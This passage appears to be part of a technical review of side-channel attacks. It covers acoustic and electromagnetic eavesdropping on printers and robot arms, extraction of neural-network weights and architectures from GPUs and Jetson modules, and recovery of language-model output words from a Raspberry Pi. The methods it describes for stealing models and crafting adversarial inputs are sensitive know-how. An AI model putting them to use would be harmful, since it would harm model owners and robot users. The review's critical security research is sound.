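In the same year, Hojjati, Adhikari and colleagues described a similar attack on manufacturing equipment in *Leave Your Phone at the Door*. According to a blog post about their work, *Leave your phone at the door* (2016), the machines included a computer-controlled mill and a 3D printer, and a phone call to someone standing beside the machine could be enough to make the recording. Gatlin and colleagues report that, after a person had helped correct the errors, the reconstructed lines had gaps of 0.5 to 4.2 millimetres at their ends and angles that were off by up to 3 degrees.

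The longest distances come from a study of design theft by Jamarani, Afroze and colleagues (2026). They hid two phones 60 centimetres from a LulzBot printer and recorded sound and magnetic fields. Their neural network recovered 98.9 percent of the commands for a key-shaped object. A command counted as recovered if every number in it was within a set tolerance of the original. They then tested a range of distances, with 12 prints at each:

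| Distance | Commands recovered |
|---|---|
| 30 centimetres | 99.2 percent |
| 60 centimetres | 98.4 percent |
| 70 centimetres | 98.0 percent |
| 75 centimetres | 92.4 percent |
| 100 centimetres | 78.8 percent |
| 130 centimetres | 69.2 percent |
| More than 150 centimetres | Below 65 percent |

Some of these figures are odd. The signal-to-noise ratio of the sound fell by more than 6 dB between 70 and 75 centimetres, although the extra distance should reduce it by less than 1 dB, so something else probably changed. The magnetic readings fell only about threefold between 30 centimetres and the farthest position. Under the inverse-cube law they should have fallen more than a hundredfold, so they can't have come from the printer alone. If a listener still recovers more than 60 percent of the commands when the noise is louder than the signal, the tolerance may be generous or many of the commands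 may be easy to guess.

A phone beside a desktop printer can recover most of a design, but the method stops working somewhere between half a metre and 2 metres from the printer. This broad pattern is more believable than the individual numbers.

### An industrial printer

In *Turning Hearsay into Discovery*, Dolgavin, Gatlin and colleagues (2025) point out that all earlier attacks were on simple desktop printers, which make few valuable parts. They tested a Sintratec S2, an industrial machine that fuses plastic powder with a laser. Two small, fast mirrors steer the beam, so the part of the machine that draws the shape has no steps to count.

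They connected 11 probes to the machine and rebuilt the top of its enclosure to fit them. They could not measure the mirrors' control currents with clamps, so they wired into a test point on each mirror's control board, where the voltage represents the mirror's intended position. That is closer to reading the command itself than to picking up an emanation.

Even so, the results were rougher than for the desktop printers. The reconstruction of a gear recovered 90 percent of its volume but wrongly added material equal to 37 percent of that volume. For a standard test bar, reconstructions from single prints recovered 75 to 79 percent and wrongly added 8 to 9 percent. Combining recordings of three identical prints improved these figures to 81 and 7 percent. The best results given in the abstract, 90 percent recovered and 7 percent wrongly added, come from different objects.

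Their method also used information about each part. The gap-filling step depended on the part's shape, and they corrected the proportions using the original design, reasoning that a dishonest manufacturer could measure the finished part with a caliper. Someone who had never handled the part would do worse.

### The desktop arm

A robot arm swings several joints together, unlike a printer, whose nozzle moves along straight axes. The main direct evidence on arms is a 2022 experiment by Shah and colleagues on the uArm Swift Pro, a desktop arm with three stepper motors. The motor in the base, beside the microprocessor, handles the Y axis, and the other two mainly handle X and Z. The researchers recorded seven kinds of movement, covering each axis alone and every combination of axes.

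They collected about 7,800 recordings of movements, at five speeds and over six lengths, and kept a fifth for testing. That leaves roughly 22 test recordings for each kind of movement under each condition. The classifier chose only among the seven kinds of movement, so this was a closed-set test. The table gives the percentage of movements it identified correctly at increasing speeds.

| Movement | 12.5 mm/s | 25 mm/s | 50 mm/s | 75 mm/s | 100 mm/s |
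|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Z | 100 | 92 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| X and Z | 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Y | 93 | 83 | 58 | 58 | 54 |
| X and Y | 89 | 70 | 47 | 68 | 63 |
| Y and Z | 95 | 58 | 76 | 55 | 57 |
| X, Y and Z | 94 | 69 | 70 | 70 | 45 |
| All movements | 96 | 84 | 85 | 80 | 77 |

Movements that did not involve the base motor were almost always identified correctly at any speed, but movements that did became hard to tell apart as the arm sped up. Shah and colleagues suspect that the signals from the base motor and the microprocessor beside it interfere. At full speed, a listener could reliably tell whether the base was turning, but often not what the other joints were doing at the same time.

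Accuracy also varied with the length of the movement, falling from 96 percent at 1 millimetre to 91 percent at 2 and 78 percent at 5, then rising to 89 percent at 10 and 96 percent at both 25 and 50. The dip has no obvious physical cause. Shah and colleagues write that the results were much better at 5 millimetres than for shorter movements, but their table shows the lowest accuracy there, so the 78 percent is less certain than the other figures.

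According to the abstract, an eavesdropper can identify movements with "at least 96% accuracy". The paper's tables show this at only one of five speeds and three of six lengths, so 96% is the best result, not the minimum.

They also recorded four warehouse routines: pushing, pulling, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, and packing. The classifier identified the routine correctly 100, 88 and 88 percent of the time in three sets of recordings. Their results table lists 57 percent for packing in two of the sets, and 100 percent for the other routines in all three. But they write that the classifier mistook some pulling for packing in one of those two sets, and some pick-and-place for packing in the other. The 57 percent therefore seems to be the share of "packing" labels that were correct, not the share of packing recordings that the classifier recognised.

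These figures rest on little data. There were about 400 recordings of routines, which leaves about 80 for testing, or roughly seven for each routine in each set. A score of 57 percent could therefore mean that four out of seven "packing" labels were right. Some of the 400 were altered copies of other recordings, which the researchers made to imitate wear and drifting calibration. If a recording went into the training data and its altered copy into the test data, the test was easier than one on entirely new recordings.

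Shah and colleagues expected a heavier package to increase the emissions, because the motors need more power to lift it. But weights up to the arm's limit of 1 kilogram made no measurable difference, and neither did switching on the suction pump that grips the package. These results fit their suspicion that most of the signal came from the microprocessor, which issues the same movement commands for a full box as for an empty one.

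The researchers did not test how far away the antenna could be. Most of the signal was below 500 kilohertz, so a nearby antenna would be in its near field, where the signal should fade steeply with distance. They had in mind an attacker with inside access, such as a technician who could hide a small antenna beside the robot.

### Checking a robot by its sound

*WaveVerif* (Erdogan, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) used the same model of arm to study a defence against attackers who take over a robot's software and send back false reports. The researchers recorded sound instead of radio emissions to check from outside whether the robot had done what its operator told it to do. They used a phone or similar microphone 30 centimetres to 1 metre away. Three of the four researchers also worked on the 2022 experiment, so the two studies are not fully independent.

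Four kinds of classifier, tested on the same seven movements, were 80 to 85 percent accurate at the slowest speed. All four recognised X and Y movements more than 90 percent of the time but did much worse on XZ, YZ and XYZ, where some scores fell below 60 percent. The best classifier identified 86 percent of the warehouse routines correctly and the worst 74 percent.

Faster movements were generally easier to recognise from sound, the opposite of the result in the radio experiment. Distance had little effect. All four classifiers did best at 50 centimetres, slightly better than at 30, and lost only a few points at 1 metre. Filtering out background noise did not help, and one of the two filters made the results worse.

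This kind of check avoids part of the closed-set problem because the checker already knows which movement the operator ordered. If the robot does something that is not on the classifier's list, the classifier will probably give it a label that doesn't match the order. But the scores are for direction, so a robot that moved the right way but too far might pass.

False alarms are a bigger difficulty. If the classifier is right 85 percent of the time, it will flag about one correct movement in seven. A job of ten movements would finish without a false alarm only about 20 percent of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. Classifying whole routines would cause fewer false alarms, but even the best classifier would flag one correct job in seven.

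Erdogan and colleagues recorded a robot arm only while it was carrying out its commands, so they measured how well sound distinguishes movements. The idea that sound could also reveal a hijacked robot is an inference they did not test.

### From steppers to servo drives

None of the arm or printer studies tested a full-size industrial arm, a mobile robot, a drone or a humanoid. The robot arm in Khan and colleagues' controller experiments was also small.

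Factory arms normally use servo drives, which measure the position of each joint many times a second and adjust the current to correct any error. The current therefore depends on gravity, friction and load as well as on the movement, so the same reach would produce different currents with a full box and an empty one. There are also no steps of known size for a listener to count.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the weight of a package might show up in the emissions of a larger arm, which draws more power. They did not test this, but it is plausible, more so for servo drives than for steppers. Varying loads would also make it harder for an eavesdropper to work out the arm's path, because a change in the signal could mean a different movement or just a different load. Gatlin and colleagues argue that measuring motor current should work on every type of motor, but they tested only steppers.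 The closest thing to a test of that claim is the industrial printer, where the researchers had to wire into the position signal.

It is unclear how these results carry over to larger machines. Larger motors and drives emit more strongly, but a safety fence usually keeps people and their phones farther away. The strongest results above come from sensors within about 70 centimetres of a small machine on a table. Getting that close to a full-size arm would often mean standing within its reach.

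### Several machines at once

In one experiment, Jamarani and colleagues ran a Creality printer beside the target, a LulzBot, while recording. The Creality was smaller, quieter and farther from the phones, and they could easily separate its weaker signals from the LulzBot's. They acknowledge that they tested only cases where the target was the dominant source.

A production line may have a row of identical arms doing the same job slightly out of step. Being close to one arm would help an eavesdropper pick out its magnetic signal, because in the near field an equally strong arm twice as far away is 18 dB weaker. Sound loses only about 6 dB when the distance doubles, and hard walls and floors reflect it, so a microphone would pick up much more of the neighbouring arms. None of these studies tested two similar machines side by side. Van Eck could separate similar computer terminals, but he relied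 on differences in how strongly each one radiated at different frequencies, so his result doesn't show whether identical arms could be separated.

### Scripted and learned motion

In all of these experiments the machine followed prewritten commands. A robot that runs a learned policy, a neural network that chooses each movement from current sensor readings, may never make exactly the same movement twice. It can change speed and direction partway through a reach, usually with several joints moving together.

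The arm classifiers did worst under these conditions. The accuracy of Shah and colleagues' classifier fell as the arm sped up, and both arm studies had trouble with movements that combined certain axes. Both studies also trained their classifiers on movements of fixed length at constant speed. A learned reach does not fit neatly into a list of seven movements. Whole routines may be easier to classify, since packing a box involves a similar sequence of events however the arm moves, but the four routines tested were also scripted, and the classifier still confused packing with others.

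The printer studies are more encouraging in one respect, because Song and colleagues did not need to train their program on the shape they wanted to recover. They classified short pieces of movement and joined them together. In principle, the same method could reconstruct a movement that nobody had recorded before. But it depended on a machine that moved along one axis at a time, at a few known speeds, with a stepper motor for each axis. An arm under a learned policy would probably meet none of these conditions, and no experiment here tests how well the method would work without them.

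Learned motion also rules out combining repeats, as Song and colleagues did with ten layers and Dolgavin and colleagues with three prints.

An owner monitoring a robot has to know which emissions are normal. Shah and colleagues suggest watching a robot's emissions for drift, which suits a machine that repeats the same movements. If every reach is different, normal emissions vary much more, so a worn joint or a malicious change is harder to detect. Erdogan and colleagues' approach adapts more easily, because the neural network still sends commands to the motors and the owner could compare each command with the sound of the movement it produced. The owner would need a record of the commands that an attacker could not alter. The comparison would only show whether the arm had followed the network's commands so, like the controller monitors, it would miss a bad decision by the network.

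## Experiments on AI chips with a probe at the board

The sound of a robot's motors can show whether an arm followed its commands, but in an AI-driven robot those commands come from a neural network on a computing module. Researchers have also recorded electromagnetic emanations from the chips that run such networks, mostly with a small probe held against the chip or its circuit board. This is the best position for picking up the signal, so the results show what someone could learn if they can touch the chip.

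### What there is to learn

A network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers. Each layer mostly multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. The first layer's inputs come from outside the network, such as from a camera. The last layer's output might be a label, a word or a movement.

Anyone who recovers the architecture and all the weights has a working copy of the network. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training a large language model, so a copy can be worth stealing. An attacker with a copy can also search in private for inputs that fool the original, such as a slightly altered image that the network mislabels. For robots, such inputs may be a bigger worry than theft of the network.

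Researchers need known inputs to test their guesses about a network's weights, and known weights to recover an input in the same way, so keeping either secret helps protect the other. An eavesdropper beside a working robot would often know neither, unless the builder used a network whose weights anyone can download.

### From microcontrollers to robot modules

In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) made the first full recovery of a neural network, from two microcontrollers, small chips found in devices such as wearables and cameras. They recovered the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the function each neuron applied to its weighted sum of inputs, and the weights. They first removed the chips' packaging, then fed the chips random inputs that they knew. They argued that better antennas would make removing the packaging unnecessary, but did not test this.

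In a preprint, *CSI Neural Network* (2018), the same researchers also recovered a network's inputs from a single measurement, once they knew the network. They pointed out that a slightly wrong value for a weight can still be useful, whereas a slightly wrong encryption key is worthless. Mohammadi and colleagues are less optimistic about small errors because, in the work they reviewed, mistakes in the early layers distorted the results for deeper ones.

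*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (2021) lists the requirements of other early experiments, which also relied on prior knowledge. One group recovered inputs from a small microcontroller, but had to know the whole network and switch off the chip's other functions. Another group used the power consumption of a Raspberry Pi to tell networks apart, but only within a known set of networks.

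GPUs are harder to attack because they do hundreds of calculations at once. Before *BarraCUDA* (2023), researchers had recovered only network architectures from them. In its published version, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2025) report recovering weights from image-recognition networks on Nvidia's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano modules. They knew the architecture, chose the inputs and placed a probe near the GPU. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the attack on the Jetson Nano took about 15 million recordings over ten days.

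### The first layer of a small network

In Kraken, their 2026 follow-up, Horvath and colleagues needed far fewer recordings than the millions used in BarraCUDA. The target was again a Jetson Orin Nano, running a network with two layers of 32 small filters. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer, nine per filter. They report the average number of recordings needed as both 300,000 and 100,000, without reconciling the two figures. At BarraCUDA's recording rate, 100,000 would take under two hours.

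The target was also more realistic in that it used Tensor Cores, the circuits in modern GPUs that multiply blocks of numbers. Most large networks use them, but BarraCUDA had tested only the GPU's general-purpose circuits, at a lower clock speed.

The improvement came from a better leakage model. A GPU divides its work into groups of 32 threads that run in step, and in this network the threads of a group multiplied the same weights by different inputs. The earlier model predicted the bit flips of one thread and treated the rest as noise. Horvath and colleagues predicted the total bit flips for 16 results that depended on the same weight. If those results were independent, the square-root rule for partly predicted chips implies that this change alone would raise the correlation fourfold and cut the number of recordings needed sixteenfold. A network also reuses each weight at several moments,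 and combining three of these moments identified one weight after just over 10,000 recordings. The position of the probe mattered more than any of these refinements.

The researchers also chose the inputs. Each result depended on four weights, and they set three of the four inputs to zero so that only one weight affected the result. This left 256 possible values to test instead of more than four billion combinations. A robot's camera would very rarely supply inputs like these, and the researchers expected an attack without chosen inputs to need more recordings.

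They attacked only the first layer. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's results, which an attacker cannot set directly. Horvath and colleagues still consider it challenging to recover every layer of a network, largely because of the computing it would take. A network in use may have millions or billions of weights, rather than 288.

### A graphics card at one metre

Horvath and colleagues also used an antenna to record emanations from an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a published language model with about a billion weights. They placed the antenna 25 centimetres away with the computer's glass side panel removed, and 100 centimetres away with glass in between.

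A language model makes one pass through its network for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. The passes were clearly visible in the recordings, so a listener could count the tokens. Handling more requests at once made each pass longer, though not in proportion.

To test whether the emissions depended on the model's inputs and weights, the researchers compared recordings in which a value stayed fixed with recordings in which it changed at random. A difference greater than chance shows that some information about the value escapes, but not that anyone could decode it. They found an effect with 50,000 recordings when the entire input changed, and with 300,000 when a single weight in the first layer changed. In these tests the card processed 32 or 128 copies of the same input together, which presumably made the effect easier to detect.

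They then tried to extract weights from 100 centimetres away, through glass. Each result depended on eight weights. They assumed they knew seven and searched 5,106 possible values for the eighth, using two million recordings. They show three examples, each from a different block of weights in the first layer, in which the right value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. By chance, the right value would land in the top twelve about once in 425 tries, so the leak is probably real. But they extracted no complete set of unknown weights at that distance, and they did not recover any of the text that the model read or wrote. They also assumed that the attacker had already identified the architecture.

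One million recordings at 25 centimetres without glass gave better results than two million at 100 centimetres with it. The distance and the glass changed together, so the comparison does not show how much each one mattered.

Setting inputs to zero does not work on a language model, because the model turns each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first layer. Horvath and colleagues suggest that a thief might not need all the weights, because many developers take a published model and train only a small set of additional weights. They ran only the published model, so they did not test this. They write that the long-distance leak can be observed but that "exploiting it is not yet practical."

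### A language model on a Raspberry Pi

Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, tried to recover a network's output instead of its weights. They ran a version of the same Llama model on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, without a GPU. The model's weights are public, so the researchers already had them.

Their recordings show the model's 16 main layers one after another, then a final step that scores each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary. This step revealed the most about which token the model produced.

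The researchers asked the model to say "hello" and then one of 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" or "depression". They trained a classifier on recordings of the final step. Choosing only among these 50 words, it identified the right one 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

The classifier often gave wrong answers with high confidence for medical words that were not in its training data. Alhalawani and colleagues point out that an eavesdropper could still infer from these answers that the user was discussing a medical topic.

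To cover words outside the list, they trained a second program to estimate the model's internal state just before the final step. They then used the published weights to turn this estimate into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The table shows how often each method put the right word first, for the 50 words in the training recordings.

| Recordings per word | Choosing among 50 words | Choosing among 128,256 tokens |
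|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.1 percent | 0 percent |
| 250 | 89.0 percent | 0 percent |
| 500 | 93.8 percent | 64.6 percent |
| 1,000 | 96.4 percent | 89.9 percent |
| 2,000 | 97.2 percent | 94.3 percent |

The main training set held only about 1,690 recordings of each word, so it is unclear where the 2,000 in the last row came from.

The harder test used 25 words that the program had not been trained on. In its best version, the right word ranked among the first 100 in 67 percent of cases, with a median rank of 54, but never in the top five. In another version, the program's guesses for "clinic" tended to be words like "doctor" and "patient". An eavesdropper would therefore learn the general subject but seldom the word itself. Some of this success may also come from the training material, because a program trained on 50 mostly medical words might rank any medical word fairly high, whatever the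 emissions. Unseen words from the same field did rank better than others.

They also tried to rebuild the user's request from the estimated internal state. The rebuilt request contained the exact keyword in 88.7 percent of 1,024 tests. But every request told the model to repeat a word, so the keyword was also in the answer. Recovering an ordinary request would be much harder, because the answer seldom repeats it.

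Other conditions were also favourable. The researchers placed the probe against the underside of the board, directly below the processor, fixed the clock speed, and had their software send a signal marking each calculation of interest. They describe an eavesdropper who trains on one board and listens to another, but report no test on a second board. In tests on industrial controllers, Boggs and colleagues found that switching to another unit sharply increased the number of false alarms. Alhalawani and colleagues think recordings from several sessions and better alignment would solve most of these problems, but expect GPUs to be harder to eavesdrop on because they are faster and more parallel.

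### How parallel work hides weights

Brosch and colleagues measured how quickly that protection builds up. To check their simulations, they built a row of multiplying units on a reconfigurable chip (an FPGA) and varied how many ran at once. They measured the chip's total power use, not its radio emissions, but expect the same limit for a probe that picks up emissions from the whole chip.

With one unit running, about 20,000 recordings were enough to recover two weights. With eight or more, 100,000 recordings were not enough to recover any, because some wrong guesses fitted the measurements better than the right ones. In the noise-free simulation, the limit was about 15 units. The real chip was hard to attack even with one unit, because the right guess had a correlation of 0.79 with the measurements and the best wrong guess had 0.77. The researchers had also slowed the chip to 1 megahertz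 to get clean measurements, while the Jetson in the Kraken experiment ran at 920 megahertz.

More recordings would probably not help much, because the units shared each input and their activity rose and fell together. In chips where each unit works on a different input, the other units' activity behaves more like random noise, and an attacker can overcome it with more recordings. Another group had earlier recovered the weights from a chip with nine such units.

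This seems to conflict with Kraken, since a Jetson's GPU does far more than 15 calculations at once. But Horvath and colleagues held their probe over one small part of the chip, where the threads they recorded multiplied the same weight by different inputs, so much of the parallel work added to the signal they were predicting. In Brosch and colleagues' chip, each unit had its own weight, so the other units only added noise. The number of parallel units is therefore a poor measure of safety unless one also knows how the chip divides its work and how small an area the attacker can isolate. An antenna across the room picks up signals from the whole chip, which helps explain why Horvath and colleagues had to assume seven weights out of eight in their test at 100 centimetres.

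A chip's degree of parallelism is easy to detect. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) identified how many units an FPGA accelerator used and how many bits it gave each number. The classifier was more than 95 percent accurate on a single recording and made no mistakes on averages of four. It worked without knowledge of the inputs and while the chip's processor ran other software. However, it only had to choose among eight known designs, and the sensors were circuits on the chip itself. Such sensors are a realistic threat where several customers share a chip in a data centre, but these results are little evidence of what a probe or antenna would pick up.

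### No robot yet

No published study appears to have targeted a robot's perception or control network. Mohammadi and colleagues list drones and autonomous vehicles among the exposed devices because strangers can get close to them, but none of their case studies involves one. The nearest evidence comes from work on Jetson modules, which were tested as development boards on a bench.

The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues covers 30 to 40 representative studies, mostly from 2020 to 2025 and mostly on image-recognition networks. It concludes that networks remain vulnerable on ordinary processors, GPUs and custom accelerators, and that defences still have significant gaps. It describes transformers, the design behind language models, as largely unexplored, and the Kraken and Raspberry Pi experiments have only begun to change that. The conclusion that networks remain vulnerable is fair for a chip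 in a laboratory, but the case studies that rely on power use or emissions depended on physical access, and their attacks on weights also needed a known architecture and chosen inputs.

The main results are also not independent confirmations of one another, because Lejla Batina of Radboud University in the Netherlands co-authored *CSI NN*, BarraCUDA, Kraken and the Raspberry Pi study.

An eavesdropper on a working robot would lack most of the experimenters' advantages. The eavesdropper would neither choose nor know the pictures coming from the robot's camera, the processor changes speed with the load, and other programs run alongside the network. The computing module usually sits inside a casing on a machine that moves, so the eavesdropper would have to open the robot to attach a probe. Someone who could do that might find it easier to copy the network from the robot's memory, unless the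 builder had encrypted it.

The owner is in a much better position because it knows the weights and can run the same test input as often as it likes. An open question about monitoring controllers is whether emissions would reveal that somebody had replaced a network's weights. Horvath and colleagues could detect a change in a single weight, using 300,000 recordings and many copies of one input. Replacing all the weights should be easier to detect, but nobody has tested this on a robot.

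## Experiments on AI chips from metres away

An antenna across a room cannot isolate the signal from one part of a chip, so it misses most of the detail needed to extract a neural network's weights. It can still pick up a rough record of how busy the card is from moment to moment. That record is often enough to work out the network's architecture, and researchers have captured it from steadily greater distances.

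### Starting at the power cable

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. A GPU runs a network in steps, each a single kind of operation, such as a convolution, which slides small filters across an image. All the cores must finish one step before the next begins, and the current drops sharply while they wait for one another. These drops mark the boundaries between steps, and the shape of the signal between drops depends on the kind of step.

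The researchers trained a program on recordings of 500 networks and tested it on others. On a Titan V card, it correctly labelled 96.8 percent of the moments in the recordings, but convolutions filled about three-quarters of the test recordings, so always answering "convolution" would have scored about 75 percent. When the program reported average pooling, a brief step that shrinks an image by averaging neighbouring values, it was right only 37 percent of the time. Even so, it recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 test networks.

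The method was also 94.5 percent accurate when the researchers trained the program on one GTX 1080 card and tested it on another. It did much worse on old cards after training on newer ones. In the 2022 conference version, Maia and colleagues state that the attacker has to know the size of the input and how many inputs the GPU processes together. The attacker also has to get a sensor inside the computer.

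### Out of the case

In 2022 Zhan, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Graphics Peeping Unit* that radio signals from a computer's GPU can reveal which website its user has opened. The GPU helps to draw web pages, and to save energy it changes the speed of its memory as the load rises and falls. Each speed produces a radio signal at its own frequency, which appears when the GPU switches to that speed and vanishes when it switches away. Different pages cause different patterns of switching. Later studies used the same signal from a distance on other targets.

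The classifier had to identify which of 50 popular websites was open, so guessing would be right 2 percent of the time. From 6 metres away, it was right 93.2 percent of the time for an Nvidia GTX 1650 in a case with a translucent side panel, and 78.3 percent for an AMD RX 580 in an all-metal case. Because both the card and the case differed, the comparison does not show how much the metal case reduced accuracy. The office was too small for the researchers to test beyond 6 metres. In separate measurements, a plaster wall weakened the signal by about 1 dB and a concrete wall by 4 to 9 dB.

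The classifier's accuracy depended more on how it was trained than on distance. When Zhan and colleagues trained it on an RTX 3060 running Linux and tested it on the same card running Windows, or the other way round, it was right only about 5 percent of the time. Training it on both systems brought accuracy back to 64 percent. The method failed altogether on AMD cards under Windows, because they seldom changed speed when a page opened. On some cards the researchers could also detect when a user pressed a key, but they found no sign of which key it was.

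They then fixed the memory speed to see whether the leak would stop. On Nvidia cards, another signal appeared, whose strength rose and fell with the amount of data moving in and out of memory. This signal was more revealing, raising the accuracy on websites from 63.9 to 89.1 percent for the RTX 3060 under Windows.

Several of the same researchers used this second signal to study neural networks in *CLAIRVOYANCE*, a 2022 workshop paper by Liang, Zhan and colleagues. They placed an antenna 2 metres from a computer with an RTX 2080 card, first with nothing in between and then with a 16-centimetre drywall partition. They could identify the main layers of two well-known image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, by eye, and they estimated a layer's settings from how long it ran. For the same input, for example, a layer with 64 filters took about twice as long as one with 32.

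Liang and colleagues call their results preliminary and give no accuracy figure. They chose the networks themselves, so they knew which layers to look for. They had trouble telling the shortest steps apart, and they could not distinguish the layers at all when the network processed three images of 28 by 28 pixels.

### Why the structure leaks

The longest reported range for recovering the structure of an unfamiliar network is 6 metres, achieved by Xiao and colleagues with a system they call ModelSpy. They presented it in February 2026 at NDSS, a leading computer security conference, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award, according to *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, a statement from KAIST, the South Korean university where one of the researchers works.

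ModelSpy relies on the clock model of leakage, in which memory traffic changes the signal's strength. Each layer reads its inputs and weights from memory and writes its results back, and the amount and duration of this traffic depend on the layer's type and size. Xiao and colleagues logged the memory traffic inside the card and compared it with the radio signal outside. The two rose and fell together. The researchers attribute the small differences to the card's other work, such as calculations.

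This explains why the signal reveals a network's structure but not its weights. A layer with a million weights moves a million numbers from memory whatever their values. The values affect only how many bits flip, which changes the signal far less than the start or end of a layer does. Maia and colleagues had already found that the signal at the power cable depended on the kind of operation rather than the values. Liang and colleagues state that their method cannot recover weights, and Xiao and colleagues did not try to. Horvath and colleagues did detect a faint trace of the weights at 100 centimetres, but they do not consider it practical to exploit.

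The network's input stays hidden for the same reason, since a typical vision network does the same amount of work on every picture. Websites are different because a page's content determines how much the GPU has to draw. A robot whose planning network runs longer in difficult situations might therefore reveal when it is in one, but none of these groups tested such a network.

### What ModelSpy recovered

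Xiao and colleagues used five Nvidia consumer cards, the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. KAIST calls them the latest GPUs, although they came out between 2020 and 2023. The researchers generated 2,820 networks, some random and others variants of well-known designs, and ran each one ten times on every card. They recorded radio signals in only 26,000 of the 141,000 runs. For the other 115,000, diagnostic software on their own computers logged the memory traffic directly.

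The logs are much easier to collect than radio recordings, and they are already labelled with the layer that was running. Because the traffic resembles the radio signal, the researchers could train their program mostly on logs and then adjust it with a smaller set of radio recordings. This raised the accuracy in identifying layers from 92.5 to 97.6 percent.

They tested the program on 260 networks it had not seen, with the antenna 1 metre from the computer. It identified the layer type correctly at 97.6 percent of the moments in the recordings. It also correctly identified 94.0 percent of the layers' settings, such as filter size. Unlike Maia and colleagues, they did not assume the attacker knew the size or number of the inputs.

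The 97.6 percent has the same weakness as Maia and colleagues' figure, since long layers count for more than short ones. A stricter measure is the number of corrections needed to turn the recovered list of layers into the real one. ModelSpy's lists needed an average of 14 corrections for every 100 entries, with about 5 for variants of AlexNet, a fairly simple image network, and about 20 for the much deeper ResNet-101. Lists from Maia and colleagues' method, retrained on the same distant recordings, needed 49. An eavesdropper would therefore usually get a mostly correct version of the design, which is less than the "complete architecture" the researchers describe.

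A network rebuilt from its electromagnetic signals can still be useful. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four networks this way and trained them on the same images as the originals. The rebuilt networks were within one percentage point of the originals in accuracy, though a real thief would have to find suitable training images elsewhere.

They also used the rebuilt networks to make slightly altered images to try to fool the originals. On a standard set of images in ten categories, this worked about 54 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent when they used a mixture of common designs instead. The same method might make a robot misread what it sees, but the researchers altered image files, not objects in front of a camera.

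The program can recognise new combinations of layers, but only if its training data included each type of layer and setting. It has difficulty with filters of even width, which are unusual. ModelSpy is therefore a closed-set test of single layers, but not of whole networks.

### Where the accuracy drops

Xiao and colleagues repeated their test under harder conditions, mostly on the RTX 3060 Ti and with 100 unseen networks each time. The figures for unfamiliar cards are averages over pairs of the five cards.

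| Condition | Layer types correct | Settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre, nothing in between | 97.1 percent | 88.4 percent |
| Wooden wall | 96.0 percent | 87.7 percent |
| Glass wall | 96.3 percent | 87.3 percent |
| Concrete wall | 96.1 percent | 85.7 percent |
| 5 metres | 86.7 percent | 81.7 percent |
| Busy Wi-Fi router 2 metres from the computer | 96.6 percent | 85.5 percent |
| Busy Wi-Fi router 1 metre from the computer | 88.4 percent | 80.7 percent |
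| Trained on another card of the same generation | 90.1 percent | 83.0 percent |
| Trained on a card of another generation | 70.5 percent | 67.7 percent |
| Trained with one software library, tested with another | 66.9 percent | 65.3 percent |

At 7 metres, the program labelled only 42.3 percent of the moments correctly, and the researchers put its working limit at 6 metres. In the far field, a signal should weaken by about 3 dB between 5 and 7 metres. Accuracy fell steeply over this small loss, which suggests that the signal at 5 metres was already near the weakest the program could use, so the limit depends heavily on the equipment. In a preliminary trial, a larger dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres away.

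Walls made little difference, but the researchers tested them separately from distance. They report no result for 6 metres with a wall in between.

The interference test used a single router on a Wi-Fi channel close to the recorded frequencies. An office would often have no stronger source nearby, but a factory with many wireless devices might have one.

Accuracy fell most when the training data didn't match the target. In the last row of the table, the researchers trained the program on networks running in PyTorch and tested it on networks running in TensorFlow. Both are common software libraries for neural networks, but they carry out the same layer in different ways. When the researchers trained on TensorFlow and tested on PyTorch, the program labelled 82.8 percent of moments correctly. Training on both libraries restored the accuracy to about 95 percent or more. An eavesdropper therefore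 benefits greatly from knowing which card and software the target uses, or from training on many combinations.

### Robot modules

None of these groups recorded a Jetson or any other embedded module from a distance. Horvath and colleagues ran their 100-centimetre test on a desktop card, which uses far more power.

The largest difference between these experiments and a robot may be how many images the GPU processes at once. In the ModelSpy experiments, it processed between 64 and 784 together. A robot has to react quickly, so its vision network typically handles one frame at a time, or one from each camera. Maia and colleagues found that processing more images together strengthens the signal until every core is busy, and then makes each step last longer. A network running on single frames would therefore give a weaker signal with shorter layers, and all these methods had trouble with short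 layers.

Some evidence points the other way. Liang and colleagues still got a usable signal from an RTX 2080 processing a single 96 by 96 pixel image. A Jetson also has far fewer cores than a desktop card, so one frame keeps it busier and each layer takes longer.

A Jetson's GPU also shares memory with the main processor, whereas a desktop graphics card has its own memory, which the rest of the computer does not normally use. On a Jetson, traffic from the vision network would therefore mix with traffic from the camera, the motion planner and everything else running. None of the published tests included this mixed traffic.

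Jetson users often run networks through TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding them up, which merges some layers. Xiao and colleagues found that merging layers did little harm to the attack once they added the merged types to the program's list of layers. But they did not test TensorRT, and their results for PyTorch and TensorFlow suggest that an eavesdropper would have to train the program on TensorRT specifically.

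A robot also moves, so it might be within a listener's 6-metre range only part of the time. That might be enough, since recording one run of a network took about 0.12 seconds on average in the ModelSpy tests.

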